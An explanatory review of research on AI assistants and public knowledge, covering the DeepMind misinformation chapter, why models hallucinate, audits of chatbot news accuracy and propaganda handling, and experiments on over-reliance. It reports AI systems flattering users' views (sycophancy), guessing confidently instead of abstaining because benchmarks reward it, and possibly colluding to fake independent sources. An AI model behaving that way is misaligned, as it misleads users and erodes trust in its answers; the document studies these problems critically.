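# AI assistants and the information ecosystem: false content, dependence and the narrowing of views

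## What the DeepMind chapter predicted

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks for a user in ordinary language. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In the process, it stores a great deal of information about the world in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Many assistants also use retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually from the web, for the model to use in its answer. Even with this training and retrieval, a model can make up a plausible but false statement, which researchers call a hallucination.

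People can check only a small part of what they believe, and they depend on scientists, reporters, teachers, reference books and each other for the rest. A society's information ecosystem is made up of the people, institutions and technologies through which it produces, checks and passes on information, and it now includes AI assistants.

In April 2024 Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report on how such systems might affect their users and society. The report covers more than the chatbots of the time. It defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Chapter 16, by Nahema Marchal and five co-authors, deals with misinformation, meaning false information whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The chapter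 uses "disinformation" for false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to cause harm. The distinction matters because only one of the chapter's four risks requires a propagandist. The other three could arise from assistants working more or less as their makers intended.

### The four risks

Gabriel and colleagues expect that if an assistant adapts to its user and becomes something like a companion, the user will take its statements at face value, including false ones. People believe a claim more readily when it comes from a friend or relative, and they tend to see autonomous AI systems as competent. Poor understanding of the technology increases the risk, since people who do not know that models hallucinate have little reason to watch for it. The evidence for this prediction is indirect. The research on trusted sources dates from 2017 and concerns friends and family, and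 the research on digital literacy concerns the internet in general. The chapter describes no experiment that follows people as they come to trust an assistant and measures whether they believe more falsehoods.

The prediction about entrenched views starts with how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. The model may therefore learn to give people answers they like, and if it has access to a user's past behavior, it may learn to fit its answers to that user's worldview. Researchers now call this sycophancy. One-sided answers then reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already thinks, and the user grows more confident and harder to correct. Across a whole society, this would lead to what Gabriel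 and colleagues call epistemic fragmentation, in which groups hold conflicting pictures of reality and stop engaging with each other's beliefs. They also describe a more extreme scenario in which people let an assistant guide their political choices or even vote on their behalf, and lose the habit of taking part in public life.

The closest evidence for this prediction in 2024 came from social media, where recommender systems, the algorithms that select what each user sees, had long drawn similar accusations. That evidence gives the prediction little support. Gabriel and colleagues themselves report that recent studies found recommender algorithms shaping what people see without measurably changing their political beliefs. They add that researchers had yet to settle whether online misinformation changes political beliefs at all. One could argue that the analogy is loose, because a recommender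 ranks posts that other people wrote while an assistant composes its own answers and can respond to objections, but that would also remove most of the reason for drawing on social media research.

The chapter's third argument is that as people use assistants to write articles, websites and posts, the amount of plausible text of doubtful quality will rise, and reliable information will become harder to pick out. Journalists and subject experts would lose standing. Readers might come to doubt everything they see, and people caught on tape could dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Researchers had already observed a rise in fake websites made with generative AI, which directly supports the first step. For the later steps, the chapter relies on indirect evidence, such as an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) in which deepfakes, realistic synthetic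 videos, left viewers uncertain and less trusting of news.

The chapter predicts that this polluted web will lead to homogenization, meaning that different people will encounter increasingly similar information and ideas. The argument is that people who can no longer sort through the mass of synthetic content will turn to capable, personalized assistants, and will then all see much the same material. This argument takes up two sentences and cites one work, Epstein and colleagues (2023).

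The remaining risk is deliberate manipulation. Repetition makes false claims more believable, partly because it suggests that many others agree, and corrections often fail to undo the effect. An assistant talks with its user often and in private, so a propagandist who gained control of one could gradually shift a voter's opinions. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because every conversation is different and there is no public post to examine. Assistants could also run astroturfing campaigns, which fake grassroots support for a cause. In 2017 the industry group Broadband for America did this without assistants, generating millions of comments under fake or stolen identities in a dispute over US internet rules. Gabriel and colleagues had somewhat better evidence on this risk than on the others. They cite studies in which AI-written arguments persuaded readers about as well as human ones,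 and a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which language models produced persuasive misinformation in 78 of 100 attempts. The test measured only what models would write on request. It remained unclear how many people such text would reach and whether it would change their minds outside an experiment.

Two of these predictions are in tension. Entrenchment would leave people with less in common, as each user's assistant drifts toward that user's outlook, whereas homogenization would leave them with more. The chapter attributes both outcomes to personalized assistants and does not reconcile them, but both could happen. If a few similar models serve almost everyone, two users on opposite sides of a dispute might receive the same few facts, examples and turns of phrase, and each might also hear that their own conclusion is the sensible one. People would then draw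 on less varied material but still reach different conclusions. It is equally possible that one effect outweighs the other, and a study that measures only the similarity of people's writing, or only the strength of their opinions, could not tell which.

### Remedies, and the doubts about them

Gabriel and colleagues qualify nearly all their recommendations. Developers could stop assistants from expressing political opinions, for instance by filtering inputs and outputs, but the filters would need constant monitoring because more powerful models may develop unplanned abilities. Developers could require assistants to cite sources, but a sufficiently advanced model might select persuasive sources over accurate ones, and some topics have few reliable sources. Developers could also limit personalization and add prompts that encourage users to think critically. Research on social media and news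 sites suggests that such prompts help people recognize manipulation, though an assistant that steers users this way without telling them would undermine their autonomy.

Detection of AI-written text looked especially weak. The chapter reports that a classifier from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, correctly flagged 26% of AI-written English texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 articles, a classifier with those rates would catch 26 of them and also flag 81 of the 900 that people wrote, so about three in four of its flags would be wrong. The rates were already old when the chapter repeated them, since OpenAI published them with the classifier in January 2023 and withdrew the tool that July. They are a poor guide to the detectors of 2026. Some of the chapter's other objections depend less on the quality of the tool. People can deliberately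 disguise machine-written text, and developers of openly released models have little control over whether anyone marks the output.

The policy proposals have problems of their own. A ban on using assistants for political campaigning might favor incumbents, who have other ways to reach voters, over newcomers and civic groups. Critics made the same complaint when social media platforms banned political advertising. Labeling rules for AI-generated content need enforcement, and critics faulted California's 2019 law on undisclosed bots for having no way to enforce it. Good evidence supports public education in some settings, but Gabriel and colleagues wanted more research on whether warning people about false claims in advance would work when the claims come from a personalized assistant.

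### From answering questions to producing knowledge

Two years later, Marchal returned to the subject with Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, both co-authors of the chapter. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) widens the account from assistants that pass information on to systems that seek it out and create it. It defines an epistemic agent as one that pursues goals to do with knowledge without sustained human input and whose actions change the information environment that others rely on. Marchal and colleagues set aside the dispute over whether an AI system can hold a justified belief, arguing that its effects on people are what matter for safety. The roles they foresee for these agents include scientists that design and run experiments, journalists that compile reports, and archivists that reorganize collections and so affect which records people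 can still find.

When agents read what other agents write, errors can spread. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent compiling a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional story about a company's impending collapse and reports it as news, which other systems then repeat. Agents could also collude to produce texts that look like several independent sources, which would create a false consensus and make it ineffective to check one source against another. This broadens the 2024 worry about propaganda, since such a consensus could arise without a propagandist.

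The 2024 chapter gave homogenization only two sentences, but Marchal and colleagues now propose a mechanism for it. They argue that agents trained on overlapping data toward similar objectives will tend to gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways, and that knowledge outside the mainstream will suffer. They also warn that personalization may shut individual users into silos. The two effects have separate causes, but the paper doesn't estimate which is stronger. It makes predictions and reports no experiments of its own. It also lists possible benefits, such as an agent catching a false claim in a political speech or helping a patient question a doctor's advice.

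Marchal and colleagues group their proposals under three headings. First, agents should be trustworthy, meaning that they show competence in a domain before anyone deploys them there, state their reasoning in a form that others can prove wrong, and are honest about the limits of what they know. Second, agents should serve people's longer-term interest in understanding as well as their wish for a quick answer. Third, the environment around agents needs strengthening with verifiable credentials for agents, signed records of where content came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted.

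These aims sometimes conflict. A user who wants to explore the flat-Earth theory may find an assistant's corrections pedantic, but leaving them out may make the theory seem more credible. Detailed explanations of an agent's reasoning can make users trust the agent too much. Signed records show who produced a text but not whether it is true, and people could use the absence of a record as an excuse to dismiss genuine material.

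It is hard to find out whether any of this would work. Marchal and colleagues regard the measurement of collective epistemic health as an open problem. Evaluators can test a single agent by checking, say, whether it challenges a false assumption in a question. To test a whole society, they would need simulations with many artificial agents, or studies that follow people and public knowledge bases for years. Loss of skill may take that long to appear, and by then the technology will have changed so much that the results may no longer apply. Marchal and colleagues also concede that societies have no single, harmonious set of goals for knowledge, so it is unclear what a healthy score would be.

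### How many people ask assistants for information

The predictions assume that many people will turn to assistants for information. Searching for information is already among the most common uses of chatbots in the United States, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Using them for news is less common. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual Digital News Report (2026). The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, found that 10% use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

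The surveys differ on the United States. Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, reads the Reuters data as showing no rise in the use of chatbots for news there or in Britain. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports Pew figures from August showing that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do. Both may be right, because Reuters counts weekly use, while Pew counts anyone who answers "sometimes" or "often".

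Estimates of political use depend just as much on the wording of the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 midterm elections, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. When Pew asked in October who was currently using chatbots for election information, the figure was 8% (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The chapter's scenario of assistants guiding political choices is therefore real but uncommon. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found ordinary chatbots recommending candidates,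 so the scenario does not require a compromised system.

These users trust news from chatbots more than other people do, but not unquestioningly. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. That gap may mean that use builds trust, or that people who already trust chatbots are the ones who use them. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, so this is a little under half of the users, if they report their habits accurately. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew that they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They may still miss many errors, since only 20% of US adults in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* said that it is easy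 to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

Far more people read AI-written answers than seek them out. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The 2024 chapter described a user who comes to trust an assistant over many conversations, but someone who reads the summary at the top of a search page may have no relationship with an assistant.

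## Why assistants state falsehoods, and how often

An assistant may state a falsehood because the model made it up, or because retrieval supplied a page that was outdated, unreliable or deliberately false. These causes need different remedies, since a model that guesses less will still repeat false claims from the pages it retrieves.

### How models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace made-up statements to the two main stages of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

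In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has not seen a particular one can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has learned the statistics of its training text well will still make errors on such facts, even if the text itself contains none. Their proof compares generating a statement with the easier task of judging one. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones, and counts the model as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain cutoff. Then:

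error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The ratio is tiny for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. A model that cannot distinguish real birthdays from invented ones will misclassify about half the statements, and by this formula nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong.

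A related result gives a rough minimum for errors on arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a statistical method of Alan Turing's. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it.

The later paper argues that hallucination is avoidable, despite the title of a 2023 paper in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala reached a similar bound, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Developers could use the second stage of training to teach models to abstain from answering when they are not confident enough. Some other errors disappear as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the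 Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% confident therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score higher.

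The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. With confidence c and penalty p, a guess scores c − (1 − c)p on average, which is above zero only when p is less than c/(1 − c). A penalty of t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few specialist hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the rest. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

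OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the trade-off with two small OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstains on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstains on 52%. The older model ranks first on accuracy alone, but if one point is subtracted for each error, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it was still guessing often. Both models date from 2025, and their scores don't indicate the error rates of 2026 models.

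The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in actual products comes from that scoring. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations do influence which models developers choose to build, but developers also have other reasons to prefer a model that answers. For example, users may not want an assistant that declines half their questions.

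### Errors that come from the web

Retrieval should help most with rare facts, because an assistant that can look up a birthday doesn't need to guess it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They add that when a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

Searching can also introduce new errors. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In another case, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Assistants also sometimes misread the pages they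 cited. Gemini claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. The fact-checks may not explain the whole gap, because fact-checkers probably pick prominent claims that other reporters also cover.

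Propagandists can fill such gaps with their own pages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT in English about a Taiwanese petition, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

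According to NPR, at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since propagandists began using generative AI to write them. An assistant can therefore cite text that another model wrote, and readers cannot tell this from the link. It is unclear how often this happens. NPR also found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as ordinary search results linked to them.

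### What the EBU and BBC measured

The EBU and BBC study remains the largest test of how assistants handle news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, drawn from real audience searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant produced them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing, where an assistant adds a slant its source lacks. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and serious accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, in 20%.

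The 45% includes true answers with a missing or irrelevant link, so it is not a rate of false answers. Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. But leaving quotations aside, journalists found serious factual errors in only 14% of Gemini's answers, the lowest share of the four assistants, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. Across all four, the EBU data show serious factual errors in 17% of answers and minor ones in another 31%. Journalists rated half the answers completely accurate. The error rate could fairly be given as either 17% or 48%, depending on whether minor errors count.

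The results depend on the questions as much as on the scoring. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The prompts also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have added to the sourcing errors. But the broadcasters lifted their technical blocks on AI systems during the test, so the assistants had more good journalism to draw on than usual. Broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with assistants for audiences, though the published examples are specific enough for others to check.

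The BBC had run an earlier round, and on its own questions the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in 2025. The share with serious accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and did not improve for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The comparison is rough because the two rounds differed. The second used free versions of the assistants while the first used some paid ones, which would understate progress. The second also included fewer fast-moving stories, which would overstate it.

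The EBU hoped to continue its research on a rolling basis, according to *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). At the time of the test, ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced before the results came out.

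A newer study also has a headline failure rate much higher than its rate of factual errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

### Propaganda and voting information

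NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines to see whether users would do better without an assistant, which none of the figures above measures. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

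The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel reports that they failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, whereas the search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15%. Both standards were lenient. A page of search results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically. A chatbot could pass with a late caveat, as Meta AI did when it attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The test covered only 15 narratives, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the results do not suggest that chatbots handle state propaganda worse than search engines do.

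The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the narratives, but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary links did. Google's summaries were right most of the time, Bing's mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. This result is more worrying because far more people see these summaries than ask a chatbot for news. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still offered useful context and links. Microsoft replied that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft.

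That test covered the six most popular chatbots in the United States, and others do worse. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. Three supplied full summaries with links and quotes, sometimes after encountering web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Such a summary may accurately report what RT published, so better accuracy would not prevent it. The user has also asked for the outlet by name, unlike someone who receives Sputnik's claims in reply to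 a neutral question.

It is easier to agree on what counts as an error in voting information, but the published error rates are hard to compare. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), published the day before the US midterms, is a machine-run review of coverage by eight news outlets. It found that outlets on the left, center and right agreed that chatbots were giving voters bad election information, but the error rates they reported came from different studies, sets of questions and months. Even a low error rate could do harm, since a voter who trusts an outdated deadline could lose the chance to vote.

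### What citations, retrieval and abstention have fixed

Assistants now supply links much more reliably. The number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 in the BBC's first round to one in its second. But a link does not guarantee that the page supports the claim. A paper from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the linked pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google responded that its summaries sometimes combine several pages. Citations make errors easier to find, but only for readers who open them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

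Retrieval has helped more, by letting chatbots answer questions about events after their training, find corrections in languages the user cannot read, and sometimes outperform the search results they draw on. It still works poorly where good pages are scarce or old ones are easy to find. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. If so, some errors occur because chatbots misread adequate sources on the first pass, and developers could reduce these errors without any change to the web.

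Abstention has improved least in the products people use. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarizes NewsGuard audits in which chatbots declined 31% of questions on controversial news topics in August 2024 and none a year later. Over that year, the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both changes to developers giving chatbots web access and having them answer more prompts. The share of answers that did not repeat a false claim also rose, from 51% to 65% of all responses, so users gained something if those answers were sound. But among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from about 26% to 35%, perhaps because they had previously declined the harder ones.

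Assistants in the EBU and BBC test were just as ready to answer, refusing 17 of 3,113 questions. If they refused as often as they did in 2024, users would lose many correct answers. Kalai and colleagues propose instead that a model decline only when its confidence falls below a stated threshold. An assistant could also report what it has found and say which parts remain uncertain. One BBC journalist criticized Gemini for not doing this and for filling the gap with explanation, when a good reporter would have stated the limits of what anyone knew.

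## What dependence does to users and to public knowledge

Epistemic dependence is philosophers' term for relying on another person or system for beliefs that one cannot or does not check. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is often rational, for experts as much as for laypeople. A patient who defers to a good doctor usually ends up with better-founded beliefs than one who tries to work everything out alone.

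By this reasoning, depending on an AI assistant is justified when the user has good grounds for thinking it reliable on that kind of question. It becomes over-reliance when the user accepts the assistant's answers more often than their accuracy warrants. Reliability is harder to judge in an assistant than in a doctor, who has a license and a reputation, because an assistant may write just as fluently when it is guessing as when it is right.

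Dependence also matters more for some things than for others. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) distinguish storing information in a device, such as saved passwords, from letting an assistant form one's beliefs. They count a belief as fully offloaded if the assistant's output helped cause it, the person acts on it, and it continues to guide that person later. Most experiments so far have lasted a single session, so they can show that an assistant changed someone's answer but not whether the new belief lasts.

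### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

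People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with an AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They opened the chat on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% overstates how much the assistant misled people, since many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. That drop is smaller than the gain from accurate answers, so people did slightly better even with an assistant that was wrong half the time, averaging about 51% correct. If people kept using it in the same way, it would need to be right on only about 36% of these puzzles to help. That threshold is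 low because most people get the puzzles wrong on their own. An assistant would have to be far more accurate to help with questions that users already answer well.

More worryingly, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they improve with experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

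When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Jones and colleagues found no evidence that participants in this second condition had learned which to trust. People tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw mistakes. In a later experiment, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

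These percentages do not show how often ordinary errors mislead people, because every argument the model made was meant to persuade. The questions were also so hard that students in a trial run answered only 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to set against a bad argument. But the effect of feedback is likely to matter outside the laboratory. A programmer soon finds out that code doesn't run, whereas someone who asks about history or politics may never learn that the answer was wrong. Even feedback may not be enough, since wrong advice still lowered people's accuracy when Shaw and Nave paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

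For most factual questions, opening the sources that the assistant cites is the closest substitute for feedback. In the surveys described earlier, fewer than half of users said they did this regularly, and those who open a source may not read enough of it to check the claim.

### What people learn and what they can do afterward

The assistants in these experiments gave wrong answers by design. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared ordinary chatbots with web search to find out whether the chatbots leave people misinformed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 UK residents research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants used a search engine or one of three chatbots from 2024. Before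 and after their research, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale.

Research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by about 0.26 points, with almost equal gains for chatbot users and search users. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and search users about 20. The title slightly overstates the result. The estimated difference was 0.02 points in the chatbots' favor, but the 95% interval, from −0.09 to 0.13, is wider than the band of ±0.05 that the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible. Chatbots might therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

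In other experiments, chatbots also did better than the alternatives or about as well. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two US survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, and found that people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that drew on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than voters with an ordinary digital guide. The increase in confidence that Shaw and Nave found among people using an assistant is therefore not inevitable. A chatbot with one well-vetted source may be safer to depend on than one that searches the whole web.

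Learning a skill differs from looking up a fact because the effort an assistant saves may be the practice the learner needs. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with fraction problems. After a short pretest, one group solved 11 problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and a control group solved them without it. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the assistant group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The effect was small, a fifth of a standard deviation, after a session of about 15 minutes. The assistant group also skipped slightly more problems, but this difference could be due to chance.

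An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its screening was flawed. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with the assistant could pass by asking it for the answers. As a result, the control group lost 43 people and the assistant group only 6. This left more of the weakest participants in the assistant group.

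How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the better-designed experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the hint users may have been more motivated, although the groups had similar pretest scores. Better evidence comes from a study of high school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite. Practicing math with GPT-4 lowered the students' scores when they later worked without it, but a version that guided them through the work reduced the harm.

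Education research as a whole is more favorable than these experiments. *The calculator analogy*, a review of how people should use language models, cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. However, *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but scored lower than a control group using traditional study methods. So students' own impressions are a poor guide to whether an assistant is helping them learn.

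### From private effort to public knowledge

People who stop practicing a skill may lose it, and others may have depended on their effort. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), from MIT's Stone Center, gives the example of a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. The engineer benefits mainly from having a working system, while posting the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly helps strangers.

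*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this imbalance mathematically. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how much risk one can bear, which is useless without the general knowledge. People who put effort into learning gain private knowledge of their own situation and add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Each person's contribution is too small to affect their own decisions, so they ignore it when choosing how much effort to put into learning.

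General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, meaning how accurately the community can estimate the current state of the world. In each period:

1 ÷ next precision = 1 ÷ (current precision + new contributions) + drift

Suppose precision is 1 and drift, the uncertainty that change adds each period, is 0.25. New contributions of about 0.33 per period keep precision at 1. If contributions fall by half, precision drops to about 0.90 in the next period.

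The assistant in the model gives users accurate advice about their own circumstances. People used to work to learn this for themselves, so they now put in less effort. At first they are better off, because they save effort and still make good decisions. But they also contribute less to public knowledge, and general knowledge declines. This further reduces the reward for effort, since insight into one's own case is less useful to someone who lacks general knowledge. The community may settle at a lower level of knowledge, or the decline may continue until no general knowledge is left, which the paper calls knowledge collapse.

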